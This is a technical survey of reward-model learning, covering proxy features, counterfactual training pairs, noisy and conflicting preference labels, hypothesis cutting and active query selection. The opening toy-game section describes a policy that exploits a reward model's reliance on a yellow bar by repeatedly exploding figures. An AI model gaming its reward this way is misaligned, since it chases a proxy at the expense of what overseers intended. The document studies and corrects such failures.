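Simulated versions of three tasks, with ten success images each and five training runs per method, give some idea of how much the result depends on luck in training, which ten trials of a trained policy cannot show. VICE alone and queries alone each solved some tasks in some runs and failed in others. The combination had the best results overall, and its results varied less by the end of training.

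### Automatic correction in the game Humans

A toy experiment tested how far a system could correct its reward model without human answers, which take time. It used a game called Humans, in which small figures flee across the screen from the left. The player saves them by getting them off the right-hand edge before they expire, and a yellow bar at the top grows with each one saved. When obstacles block the way, the player can make the rightmost figure drill through the one in front of it or make the figure explode, which clears two blocks on either side but kills that figure and any others nearby. After an explosion, a large yellow frowning face appears to show the player that this was a mistake.

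The experimenter trained a reward model on recordings of people playing well. It learned to recognise a save from the ten frames before and the ten frames after the figure left the screen. It was almost perfectly accurate on recordings kept out of training. But the bar had grown at every save, and the model had mostly learned to detect that growth. When the experimenter edited frames so that a figure escaped and the bar stayed still, the model seldom gave a reward. It gave one much more often when the bar grew and nobody escaped.

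The frowning face put a lot of yellow over the bar, and the reward model scored it higher than a real save. A policy trained against the model therefore learned to press the explode button repeatedly, which killed everyone.

The system looked for the error by comparing the highest-scoring frames from the policy's play with the saves in the human recordings. A classifier learned to tell the two sets apart in its first pass through the data, but took longer to separate levels 0–9 of the game from levels 10–19. The policy's high-scoring frames therefore differed from the human ones by more than a change of level would explain. The reward model could still have been right, since the policy might have discovered a better way to save people.

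The system then assumed the unfamiliar frames were failures, gave them low scores, added them to the original recordings, and trained a second reward model. A policy trained on this corrected model pressed the drill button repeatedly, which is nearly the best way to play. This time, the classifier could not easily distinguish the policy's high-scoring frames from the human saves.

The experimenter also tried training on both reward models together, in case the correction was mistaken. Taking the lower of the two scores led to nearly optimal play, whether the system compared scores at each moment or totals for a whole episode. Only the original model scored explosions highly, whereas both models scored saves highly, so taking the lower score favored saves. Weighted averages were less safe. Once the rewards were on a common scale, giving the corrected model double weight worked almost as well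 as taking the lower score, but equal weights gave middling, unstable results, and giving the original model double weight was disastrous.

Taking the lower score does not help if the corrected model is wrong. Suppose the policy had found a shortcut that saved more figures, and the bar had grown as usual. The shortcut's frames could have looked as unfamiliar as the explosions, and the system would have labelled them as failures. The lower score would then have discouraged the policy from using the shortcut. Automatic relabelling makes sense only where an unfamiliar high score is much more likely to be an error than a discovery. Otherwise it is worth having a person check a few of the frames, an alternative the experimenter considered.

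### A correction to behaviour that left the concept wrong

A reader later reran the code and tested the reward models on two kinds of edited frames. Frames where the bar grew but nobody was saved should have scored low, and frames where a figure was saved but the bar stayed frozen should have scored high.

Training on the policy's explosions as negatives stopped the explosions but did not teach the model what a save was. The original model gave 0.578 to frames where only the bar grew, and the corrected model gave those frames 0.597. Both models scored saves with a frozen bar near 0. The reader tried various numbers of negatives, up to the 720 used in the original experiment, and found the same pattern each time.

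The reader then added positives instead: frames of real saves, edited to freeze the bar. As few as 40 raised the score for frozen-bar saves above zero. They also cut the score from 0.516 to 0.191 for frames where only the bar grew, although the training data included no such frames as negatives. Both results are for levels that were not in the reward model's training data.

This is one informal replication in a toy game, with no report of how much the scores vary between training runs. The two starting scores, 0.578 and 0.516, differ by more than the change the negatives produced, so the small rise may be noise. The fall of 0.325 after adding positives is much larger.

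The explanation lies in which frames the policy can produce. We can treat the possible lessons as rules and see how each one labels four kinds of frame:

| Rule | Ordinary save | Explosion | Save with the bar frozen | Bar grows, nobody saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow spreads near the bar | Good | Good | Bad | Good |
| The bar grows | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| A figure is saved and the bar grows | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |
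| A figure is saved or the bar grows | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| A figure is saved | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |

Ordinary saves fit all five rules. Explosions labelled as bad rule out only the first, and adding more of them would not rule out any of the other four. More play cannot distinguish between those four either, because in the real game the bar grows exactly when a figure is saved.

A save with the bar frozen, labelled as good, rules out the second and third rules. The score for a growing bar without a save also fell, although the new label is still consistent with the rule "a figure is saved or the bar grows". That drop came from how the network generalises. Perhaps once it had to detect the save itself, it relied less on the bar in ordinary saves. Another network might keep responding to both the save and the bar. Frames where the bar grows but nobody is saved, labelled as bad,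 would rule out the remaining wrong rule directly.

Armstrong's *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (2026) illustrates the same difficulty with photographs. If every training picture of a tank was taken on a cloudy day, a classifier may learn to detect darkness instead of tanks. Adding pictures of bright, empty forests would not help, because a darkness detector and a tank detector would both reject them. Armstrong says a well-trained image model could probably learn to detect tanks because it has seen enough varied pictures. He does not count this as generalising to unfamiliar cases, since the extra data make the cases familiar. Adding pictures of tanks in sunlight is still a good solution for a developer who only wants to repair a reward model.

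### Borrowed and edited responses in language models

For reward models that score text, length and formatting can act like the yellow bar. Penalising the policy's worst outputs may remove one strange kind of long answer but leave the reward model's general preference for length. Removing that preference requires examples of short answers that are good and long answers that are bad.

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) creates some of these examples by moving responses between prompts. For instance, it might place an answer about how to bake bread under a question about who the South African president is. It labels the bread answer as worse than both answers written for that question, even the one annotators rejected. It also places two unrelated answers under the same question and labels them as a tie. Misplaced answers can be long, confident and neatly formatted, so these features don't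 predict which response wins in the added pairs.

The added data raised the accuracy of a reward model built on Gemma-2-9b-it, an open language model from Google, from 80.61% to 84.15% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. The difference was larger between policies trained with the reward models built with and without the added data. On AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares a policy's answers with those of a reference model, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 33.46% to 52.49%. This suggests that longer answers alone don't explain the gain.

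Responses written for other prompts are easy to collect as negatives, but some will be mislabeled. If a prompt asks for help with a burglary and both original answers provide it, a polite refusal written for another dangerous request is better than either, but the method would label it as worse. Mismatched answers are also easy to detect, so a reward model can learn to reject a bread recipe given in answer to a political question and still score one relevant answer above another because it is longer.

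Edited responses allow a closer comparison. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called Crome. For each question, a language model lists the attributes that should make an answer better, such as accuracy, then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one of them. If a rewrite introduces a factual error but keeps the style, the reward model learns to score the original higher. The answers in a second set of pairs differ mainly in features that should not matter, and these pairs are labeled as ties.

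These two kinds of pair serve the same purpose as the edited frames in Humans. An answer that keeps its polish but loses its accuracy is like a bar that grows when nobody is saved. The ties teach the model that polish alone earns no reward, much as the frozen-bar saves taught it that a save counts even when the bar does not move. Developers need the language model to identify the attributes that matter, but they do not have to list the misleading features in advance, which is useful because they may not know them all.

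Crome's largest gains over standard methods on RewardBench were 5.4% in average accuracy and 13.2% in one category. Best-of-n sampling is a more relevant test for a reward model that will be optimised against, and Crome kept its advantage there as n increased.

The method depends on the quality of its edits. A language model asked to make an answer more accurate may also add qualifications and examples, so that the better answer is again the longer one. Tie labels can also be wrong, since some people asking a question do want a list or a longer explanation. A developer can check for the first problem by comparing the lengths of the original and rewritten answers, but checking for the second requires people to judge the pairs.

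## Preference comparisons as constraints on the reward

Crome's edited pairs have the same form as human comparisons, with a label marking which response should score higher. Training can either shift the scores a little toward that order or treat it as a hard constraint that rules out every reward function with the opposite order, a choice that matters most when the label is wrong.

### The pull of one comparison

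Let d be the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, one comparison moves the model's parameters in the direction

(1 − σ(d)) · ∇[r(chosen) − r(rejected)]

where σ(d) is the predicted probability of the person's choice, and ∇ marks the change in parameters that widens the gap fastest. The first factor is the comparison's pull (0.88 for a pair misranked by 2 points and 0.12 for one ranked rightly by 2).

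Suppose a reward model scores the two responses in each of 100 pairs 2 points apart, always because of the same feature. If people disagree with 12 of the rankings, those 12 counterexamples push the gap down about as hard as the other 88 pairs push it up, so it stays the same. If people disagree with 30, the counterexamples push three times as hard as the other pairs, and the gap shrinks. When the model is more confident, fewer counterexamples are enough to shrink the gap. At a gap of 4 points, 2 counterexamples outweigh 98 confirmations.

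Wrong labels can do the same. Random errors seldom reverse a ranking, but they shrink the gap between the two responses' rewards. If 10% of labels are wrong, the loss is lowest at a gap of 2.2, even for pairs on which careful judges would all agree. At 30%, the best gap is 0.8. Wu found that swapping 16% of the labels halved the average gap in a model with 86 million parameters, while halving it in a model with 2 billion parameters took 33%. The smaller model still ranked more than 61% of test pairs correctly with 30% of labels swapped. In a similar test, *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced half of the training labels with arbitrary ones, and a reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench fell only from 84.3% to 75.7%.

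The second factor in the formula varies from pair to pair. A reward model first turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers, called a representation (4,096 numbers in LLaMA 7B, according to Liu and colleagues). A final layer then computes the score as a weighted sum of those numbers. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that the update to the final layer equals the pull multiplied by the distance between the two representations, and derives a similar upper limit for the rest of the network. If the model misranks two pairs by the same amount, it therefore learns less from the pair whose responses have closer representations. On RewardBench, the responses in reasoning pairs, such as a correct program and a nearly identical one with a logical error, had the closest representations and produced the weakest updates.

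In concept learning, the most informative bad answer is one with a single fault. When a good answer is edited to produce one, the two are so similar that training on the pair may hardly change a neural network. Xie, Bai and colleagues propose NormBT, which divides each pair's loss by the distance between the two responses' representations, measured relative to a running average. NormBT improved reward models built on two small language models, with gains of over 5% on some reasoning tests. However, it also amplifies the effect of labelling mistakes on near-identical responses, where annotators are probably more likely to make them.

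### Each comparison as a cut

Suppose a reward is a weighted sum of accuracy and brevity, both rated in points, and people value one point of accuracy as much as 1.8 points of brevity. The learner has to discover this ratio. If someone prefers 2 extra points of accuracy to 3 extra points of brevity, a point of accuracy must be worth more than 1.5 points of brevity. If they then prefer 2 points of brevity to 1 of accuracy, it must be worth less than 2. Each comparison divides the set of possible rewards in two, and the learner keeps the part that fits the stated preference. For a neural network, the boundary is a curved surface in a space with one dimension per parameter, and nobody can draw or store the remaining set.

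Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, work with a sample of the remaining networks instead. Their method, HSBC, learns rewards for simulated robots. People compare two short stretches of motion, and a reward network ranks them by adding up its reward at each moment. Each round has four steps:

1. Sample rewards. An optimiser adjusts 16 networks until they agree with the earlier judgements. HSBC discards any that still contradict them and fills the empty places with slightly altered copies of the others.
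2. Ask about disputed pairs. HSBC plans motions that score well on average across the 16 networks, then picks 10 pairs that the networks rank differently. Whichever way the person answers, some networks turn out to be wrong.
3. Count votes. A network gets one vote for each of the 10 answers it agrees with.
4. Cut. Only networks with all 10 votes stay in the hypothesis space.

If every label is correct and the true reward is in the space, the number of comparisons needed is at most

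K = O( ζ · [d log ζ + log(log(1/ε)/δ)] · log(1/ε) )

Here K is the total number of comparisons, and O means "up to a constant factor". ε is the share of pairs that the learned reward may rank wrongly, and δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding that share. d is the VC dimension of the rankings that the reward functions can produce, and ζ is the disagreement coefficient.

The factor log(1/ε) comes from repeated halving. Suppose the surviving rewards disagree about 40% of all pairs, and ζ is 2. Each batch in the theorem is large enough that each reward that survives it misranks at most 1/(2ζ) of the disputed pairs, here a quarter. The survivors rank the undisputed pairs correctly, because the true reward is among them, so each misranks at most 10% of all pairs. By the definition of ζ, rewards that close to the truth can disagree about at most 20% of pairs, half as many as before. Since each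 batch halves the disagreement in this way, about log₂(1/ε) batches are enough.

With randomly chosen pairs, the number of comparisons grows roughly as d/ε. Lowering the tolerated error from 5% to 0.1% multiplies 1/ε by 50 but log(1/ε) by only 2.3. The advantage over random pairs shrinks as ζ grows, and a large d requires batches far larger than the 10 comparisons HSBC used with its neural networks.

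### How one false label removes the true reward

In the accuracy example, suppose a third question offers 10 extra points of accuracy or 17 of brevity. The person should pick accuracy, since 10 points of it are worth 18 of brevity, but the choice is close and they pick brevity. Their answer implies that a point of accuracy is worth less than 1.7 points of brevity.

| Value of a point of accuracy | "More than 1.5" (true) | "Less than 2" (true) | "Less than 1.7" (false) | Votes |
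|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.5 | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| 1.5 to 1.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| 1.7 to 2 | Yes | Yes | No | 2 |
| Above 2 | Yes | No | No | 1 |

A learner that requires the reward to agree with all three votes keeps only the values from 1.5 to 1.7, which permanently excludes the true value of 1.8. The Bradley–Terry loss instead penalizes the true reward for disagreeing with the mistaken answer, and later comparisons can outweigh that penalty.

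HSBC allows for false labels by discarding rewards conservatively. The developer sets γ to the largest share of false labels expected in any batch of N, and HSBC keeps every reward that gets at least ⌊(1 − γ)N⌋ votes. With N = 10 and γ = 0.2, a reward needs eight votes. The true reward gets a vote from every correct label, so HSBC keeps it if no more than two labels in the batch are false.

As the table shows, a learner that accepts two votes keeps the true value of 1.8 but also keeps every value below 1.5, so it has learned nothing from the first answer. More generally, this tolerance could let a reward that misranks two pairs in every batch of 10 survive indefinitely. The bound on K applies only to the strict cut with correct labels.

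The limit on errors must also hold in every batch. If each label has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, a batch of 10 contains three or more errors 32% of the time, and the method has probably ruled out the true reward after three batches. The share of errors varies less in larger batches. With 100 labels and γ at 0.3, errors would exceed the limit less than 1% of the time.

Xie and colleagues tested HSBC on six simulated tasks. A program stood in for the person, ranking motions by a known reward and giving the wrong answer for a random selection of pairs in each batch. The baseline used the reward learning from PEBBLE, an earlier method that trains three networks with the Bradley–Terry loss. The table gives the average score over five runs on three tasks, measured by the known reward.

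| Task (score when planning with the known reward) | Method | No false labels | 10% false | 20% false | 30% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pole on a cart (148.6) | Baseline | 143.3 | 101.4 | 52.3 | 42.8 |
| | HSBC | 137.8 | 137.0 | 130.7 | 111.3 |
| Make a two-legged walker walk (472.9) | Baseline | 444.4 | 421.2 | 401.8 | 277.0 |
| | HSBC | 459.4 | 441.4 | 447.1 | 417.2 |
| Make a humanoid stand up (210.1) | Baseline | 107.0 | 85.6 | 84.2 | 69.3 |
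| | HSBC | 134.7 | 148.0 | 117.9 | 106.5 |

With correct labels, the two methods did about equally well on the first two tasks. With 30% false labels, HSBC kept 75% of the attainable score on the cart task, against 29% for the baseline. The other three tasks were turning a cube in a robot hand, turning a toy bunny in a robot hand, and getting a four-legged robot to stand on its back legs. HSBC came closer than the baseline to the known reward's score on all three, with and without false labels.

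In these comparisons, γ equalled the actual share of false labels, which a developer would not know. In the walking task with 20% of labels false, setting γ to 0.3 worked about as well as setting it to 0.2, but setting it to 0 worked much worse. HSBC's advantage may come partly from averaging 16 networks instead of three. The label errors were also random, so the tests did not cover shared biases such as a preference for longer answers.

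Even a rough value of γ is hard to choose for real data. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* puts the share of noisy labels at 6.1% in UltraFeedback and 1.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. Yet the people in Wu's study agreed with the existing labels in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, only 56.1% of the time. Some of that disagreement must be difference of opinion, and no value of γ is right for labels whose correctness depends on the person.

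### How much better, and how good

A comparison records which response was preferred, but not how much the difference matters. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, contrast two pairs of responses. In the first pair, the responses differ only by an obvious spelling mistake. In the second, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone picks the better response in both pairs, so the Bradley–Terry model assigns them a similar reward gap.

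The lost information matters when a policy cannot improve everywhere at once. Suppose one policy corrects the medical error, a gain of 100 units, and another polishes the style of two other answers, a gain of 0.2 units each. The second policy wins two comparisons out of three. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm that uses only comparisons can always pick the best available policy. They also found such trade-offs in a training run with direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. In that run, 27% of the prompts they tracked had a higher loss than at the start.

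They therefore asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one, and collected over 25,000 prices. Replacing the answer "#NAME?" with a proper list of data structures was worth 6.34, while a slightly more formal definition of "nuclear family" was worth 0.13. Naming a price took the labellers roughly 6–10% longer than choosing the better response. Policies trained with the prices did better on Arena-Hard, a test of answers to difficult prompts, than policies trained only on choices. However, the labellers never had to pay, and stated prices can differ from what people would spend.

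Ratings of preference strength are an alternative that takes less work to collect. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) describes a loss that multiplies the usual Bradley–Terry loss by the annotator's rating, so a preference rated 3 contributes three times the gradient of one rated 1 at the same reward gap.

Prices and ratings still measure only the difference between two responses. Someone may pay a lot to replace a very dangerous answer with a slightly dangerous one, and the slightly dangerous answer then gets the higher score. If every sampled response is bad, best-of-n sampling will return the best of them with no sign that it is bad. To learn whether a response is acceptable, developers need judgements of single responses, like the yes-or-no answers about the robot's camera images.

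### When annotators disagree

HSBC assumes that one true reward exists. If 60% of people prefer A to B and the rest prefer B to A, every reward function that ranks one above the other contradicts some of the labels. A strict cut soon removes all of these functions, while a cut loose enough to tolerate 40% disagreement removes hardly any. Fitting a reward function with the Bradley–Terry loss always produces a result, but that result is a compromise between the two groups that nobody chose.

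Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what that compromise is. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is or which instructions they followed. In their example, a chatbot advises high school students on college admissions, and the company asks users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and are each 1 unit worse off for reading the information, while the other 20% are each 20 units better off. The information benefits users by 3.2 units on average, but only 20% vote for it, so the reward model scores it 1.4 points lower than the alternative and the policy learns to leave it out.

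With more than two responses, the learned reward can rank them differently from the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it ranks responses by their Borda count, the average chance that a response beats the others. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its count is 0.6. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, so its count is 0.7. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when B scores about 0.3 above A, although most annotators prefer A.

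If C were not in the data, A would come first. Adding poor responses as negatives can therefore change the order of the good ones, even if every new label is an honest opinion. The 60% can also put A first by lying. If they claim to prefer C to B, B's count falls to 0.4 and A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this incentive to misreport. Such labels would not look like random noise.

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons of uniformly chosen pairs and a reward function that can take any shape. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) stresses that real data are sparse and reward models have to generalise across prompts, so training only approximates the Borda count. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), the tendency towards options that few people dislike may help explain why some chatbots seem bland and average.

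Randomness in individual choices can soften the problem. Suppose the high-income students care so little that they choose the Pell Grant information 45% of the time, while low-income students choose it 99% of the time. It then wins 56% of the votes. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) analyses annotators of this kind, whose choices each follow a Bradley–Terry model. It proves that the best response's average utility is at most

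[ (s/2) · (1 + e^−s) / (1 − e^−s) ]²

times that of the Borda winner, where s measures how sharply people's choices follow their utilities. The factor is 1.2 when s is 1 and 6.4 when s is 5. If people always choose whatever they like better, however slightly, there is no limit. The spelling mistake and the dangerous medical advice are close to that case, since hardly anyone picks the worse response in either pair.

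Comparisons can mislead in this way even when all the annotators agree. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, consider a policy that cannot distinguish between certain questions and must use one strategy for them all. Suppose there are three such questions, on which strategy A scores 1, 1 and 0, strategy B scores 0, 0 and 1, and strategy C scores 0.9 each time. C has the highest total, 2.7 against 2 for A, but the Borda count selects A because C is never the best on any question. C might be a habit of checking each step of a calculation, which looks like wasted effort whenever the first attempt was right. Zhao and colleagues prove that for any language model and any training method, there is a set of true utilities for which even perfect, unlimited comparisons fail. The possible loss grows with the square root of the number of strategies. This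 is a worst-case result, so it does not show how often comparisons fail in practice.

One remedy is to change how the loss combines the votes. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Hollender and Kraiczy that a suitable reweighting makes the learned ranking follow majority preferences whenever those preferences form a consistent order. Reweighting would put A back above B in the three-response example, but it would not help the low-income students, because the majority outvotes them.

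Siththaranjan and colleagues instead train the reward model to output a range of scores for each response, which is wide where the labels conflict. They tested this on HH-RLHF, in which some annotators were asked to choose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The reward model's input does not include which instruction the annotator followed. They then measured how often each model scored the harmful response higher in pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into causing harm. A standard reward model trained on all the data did so 25.1% of the time. One version of the new model did so 13.4% of the time when they scored each response by the bottom 1% of its range. Its accuracy at predicting which responses people found more helpful was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

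The low score penalises responses that are helpful by one standard and harmful by the other, as the developers wanted here. Using the average of the range instead made the new model worse than the standard one, with a rate of 32.1%, so the gain came from the cautious choice of the low score. Developers can use the width of a range to detect a dispute, but not to settle it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons do not always reveal which response has the higher average utility, because each vote counts the same however much the voter has at stake.

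## Choosing which comparisons to ask about

Many comparisons waste a labeller's time. If a reward model already predicts that 98% of people will prefer a correct answer to a blank page, another vote for the correct answer barely changes the model. Active querying lets the learner choose which comparisons people judge. Usually the policy writes several responses to each prompt, and a formula scores the possible pairs. People judge the highest-scoring pairs, and the developer retrains the reward model before the next round. Methods differ mainly in the formula they use to score pairs.

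### Removing hypotheses

*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) used a rule called volume removal to learn how people wanted a simulated car to drive. The learner holds many possible reward functions, each weighted by its plausibility. After every answer, it multiplies each weight by the probability that the reward function gave to that answer. A reward function that predicted option A with 90% probability keeps 90% of its weight if the person picks A, and 10% if the person picks option B.

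Each answer to a question removes some of the total weight on the learner's hypotheses. If p̄ is the weighted average of the probabilities that the hypotheses give to A winning, answer A removes 1 − p̄ of the weight and answer B removes p̄. The question's score is the smaller of the two, which is the least it can remove, and the learner asks the question with the highest score. With error-free answers and 16 equally plausible hypotheses, a question that splits them 8 to 8 always removes half, while one that splits them 15 to 1 may remove only one.

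Noisy answers expose a flaw in this rule, which Bıyık and colleagues (2019) discuss in *Asking Easy Questions*. Suppose the learner shows a person the same response twice. Every hypothesis predicts 50%, so either answer removes half the weight, the highest score possible. But every hypothesis loses the same half, and the learner is no wiser. Bıyık and colleagues chose questions by information gain instead:

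gain = H(p̄) − average of H(p)

Here H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty, in bits, about an answer with probability p. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about what the person will choose. The second is the uncertainty that no answer can remove, because it would remain even if the learner knew the right hypothesis.

| Predictions of two equally plausible hypotheses that A wins | Weight removed by the less helpful answer | Information gain |
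|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| 70% and 30% | 50% | 0.12 bits |
| 90% and 10% | 50% | 0.53 bits |
| 99% and 50% | 25% | 0.28 bits |
| 90% and 90% | 10% | 0 bits |

If the person picks A when the predictions are 90% and 10%, the odds between the hypotheses move from 1:1 to 9:1. Entropy sampling is a simpler rule that picks the pairs for which one reward model's prediction is closest to 50%. It has the same weakness as volume removal, because a single averaged prediction of 50% could come from any of the first three rows.

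Nobody can list all the hypotheses that a large neural network might represent, so some methods train several networks and ask about the pairs on which the networks disagree. Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017, and HSBC does it with 16 networks. Other methods estimate the uncertainty of a single network.

### Fisher information

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, treat the numbers in a response's representation as known features and ask which comparisons would pin down the final layer's weights. If z is the difference between the two responses' representations and p is the predicted chance that the first one wins, a set of comparisons carries the information

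I = Σ p(1 − p) z zᵀ

This matrix is called the Fisher information, and its inverse approximates the remaining uncertainty about the weights. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the reward gap is 0 and 0.045 when it is 3. A pair with a gap of 3 therefore needs a feature difference about 2.4 times as large to contribute as much information as a pair with no gap. Shen and colleagues compare pairs with a large gap to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, from which a spectator learns little about either player.

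Their preferred rule, D-optimal design, picks the batch that gives this matrix the largest determinant. Suppose the only features are accuracy and brevity. Two evenly matched comparisons that differ only by one point of accuracy give a determinant of 0, because they leave the weight on brevity unknown. Replacing one of them with an evenly matched pair that differs only by one point of brevity raises the determinant to 0.25 × 0.25 ≈ 0.063. If the brevity pair has a predicted gap of 3, the determinant is only 0.011. Comparing a response with itself makes z zero and adds nothing to the matrix, so this rule avoids the flaw in volume removal.

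Shen and colleagues tested eight selection rules with three open language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, on the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of HH-RLHF. Gold reward models replaced labellers. In each round, a rule chose 125 to 1,000 pairs from 20,000 candidates. The two versions of D-optimal design produced reward models that ranked test responses more accurately than those from the other six rules, found better responses in best-of-500 sampling, and varied less over five runs. Both versions worked better still with small batches and frequent retraining.

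Performance usually improved further when the learner could ask for comparisons between responses to different prompts. These comparisons could also determine the constant offset between the rewards for different prompts, which comparisons within a prompt cannot. However, if a gold reward model was trained only on comparisons within prompts, its offsets are arbitrary, and so are some of its comparisons between prompts. The experiment cannot show that people would give useful answers to the same questions.

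Fisher selection also depends on what the final layer represents. If a network gives nearly the same representation to a real citation and an invented one, z is close to zero and the rule skips the pair, even if the network often ranks such pairs wrongly. For the same reason, the rule tends to skip pairs that differ only by a small edit, even though they can isolate a single fault.

*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses a richer description of each response, based on its gradient, which is the direction in which the language model's parameters would have to change to raise the response's score. The method picks pairs whose gradients differ most from those of earlier questions. Long texts tend to produce smaller gradients, so the unadjusted rule would favour short responses. Lin and colleagues therefore scale all gradients to the same size, and report better results than earlier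 selection methods on several models and datasets.

### A case where uniform sampling fails

Developers commonly pick prompts uniformly at random. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) constructs a case where this leaves a large error.

Suppose there are 10,000 prompts, each with two responses, A and B, and the budget allows 100 comparisons. A is truly better by 9.2 points on every prompt. On 9,999 prompts, A scores one point higher than B on a first feature and the same on a second. On the last prompt, A scores 0.5 points lower on the first feature and 0.87 points higher on the second. A uniform sample has at least a 98% chance of missing the last prompt and producing 100 votes for A. The best fit then puts all the weight on the first feature and ranks A below B by 9.2 points on the last prompt, so the reward model gives almost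 all the probability to the wrong response.

Das and colleagues instead pick the prompt and pair with the largest value of

√(zᵀ H⁻¹ z)

where H is the Fisher information from earlier comparisons plus a small constant. After one question about an ordinary prompt, the second feature is still unexplored, so the learner asks about the unusual prompt next. The formula does not multiply by p(1 − p) for the new pair, which matters here. At a gap of 9.2 that factor is only 0.0001, and a rule that includes it could pass over the error.

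Under a linear reward with known features, the loss on the worst prompt shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of comparisons, so halving the loss takes four times as many comparisons. Das and colleagues also report gains over uniform sampling with GPT-2 on film reviews and Gemma-2B on HH-RLHF. In the constructed case, though, the uniform learner is right on 99.99% of prompts, so its failure matters only to a developer who cares about the rare prompt.

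### Asking only where the ranking is in doubt

A learner can be very unsure how much better one response is than another and still be sure which is better. Suppose it estimates the reward gap as 3, give or take 2, for one pair of responses and 0.2, give or take 0.8, for another. The first estimate is less precise, but the gap lies between 1 and 5, so the ranking is certain. The second gap lies between −0.6 and 1, so either response could be better.

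Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, propose asking about the pair with the largest value of

margin of error − |estimated gap|

The first pair scores −1 and the second scores 0.6, so the learner queries the second. A rule based only on the margin of error would select the first.

Zhao and Jun's rule can require far fewer comparisons. Suppose there are d pairs, each depending on a separate feature, and the true gap is 1 for every pair except one, which has a small gap ε. A rule based on the margin of error keeps sampling every pair until the hardest is settled, which takes about d/ε² comparisons. Zhao and Jun's rule drops each pair once its ranking is clear, so it needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, these expressions equal 10,000 and 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

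For a second, more elaborate algorithm, they prove a guarantee that depends on the difficulty of the particular problem. Its leading term is

ρ* = min over allocations of max over pairs of [ zᵀ H⁻¹ z / gap² ]

where an allocation is the share of questions spent on each pair, and H is the information that those shares would yield. No method that works on every such problem can improve on this term by more than a factor that depends on the largest true gap. The factor is 2.8 if that gap is 3, but about 2,750 if it is 10.

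The guarantee requires a reward that is linear in fixed features and a fresh vote each time the learner repeats a question. It also counts every wrong ranking equally. When two responses differ in reward by 0.1, people choose the better one only 52.5% of the time and lose little by getting the worse one, yet the algorithm uses most of its queries on such pairs. Das and colleagues instead measure the reward lost, so misranking a near-tie counts for little.

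Zhao and Jun tested their simpler rule on the existing human labels in HH-RLHF by training a linear layer on representations from Gemma 2. The learner chose 50 pairs at a time, and the results are averages over 50 runs. Reward models trained on the new rule's pairs predicted held-out choices more accurately than those trained with random selection or four other rules. D-optimal design did well early and then stalled, while entropy sampling started slowly and caught up. When the trained models picked the best of eight responses, two larger reward models also gave higher average scores to the responses picked using the new rule, though some of the differences were within the margin of error.

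### Conflicts between the policy and the reward model

Another sign of trouble is a response that the reward model scores highly but the policy was unlikely to write, or the reverse. Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, measure the conflict by sampling several responses to a prompt and computing, for each one,

conflict = | (r − mean r) / SD(r) − (log π − mean log π) / SD(log π) |

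where r is the reward, π is the policy's probability of writing the response, and SD is the standard deviation. A response with a reward 2 standard deviations above average and a log-probability 1 below it scores 3.

When the policy and the reward model conflict, either one may be wrong. In one case, the reward model gave 3.48 to a response that discouraged violence, and the policy needed correcting. In another, the reward model wrongly gave 3.91 to instructions for secretly dumping toxic chemicals, a kind of harm missing from both models' safety training. Liu and colleagues therefore send the prompts with the most conflict to an annotator and retrain the reward model on the answers.

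In the experiments, the policy and the reward model learned from largely different parts of the same preference data, and a gold reward model labeled the queried comparisons. The table shows the average gold reward of the resulting policies. In each row, the random and conflict columns use the same number of labels.

| Task | Minimum average conflict | No new labels | Random selection | Selection by conflict |
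|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (lower is safer) | 1.4 | 3.92 | 2.27 | 1.59 |
| Safety (lower is safer) | 1.6 | 3.92 | −0.64 | −2.90 |
| Helpfulness (higher is better) | 1.0 | −2.32 | 0.22 | 2.33 |
| Helpfulness (higher is better) | 1.5 | −2.32 | 1.03 | 3.36 |

Selection by conflict gives the best results in every row. The gold model both supplied the labels and measured the results, but the advantage was similar when GPT-4o supplied the labels. Liu and colleagues also report that a higher threshold gives better results with fewer labels, which they attribute to the choice of questions. But random selection also improved with a higher threshold and fewer labels, so something else must explain part of that trend.

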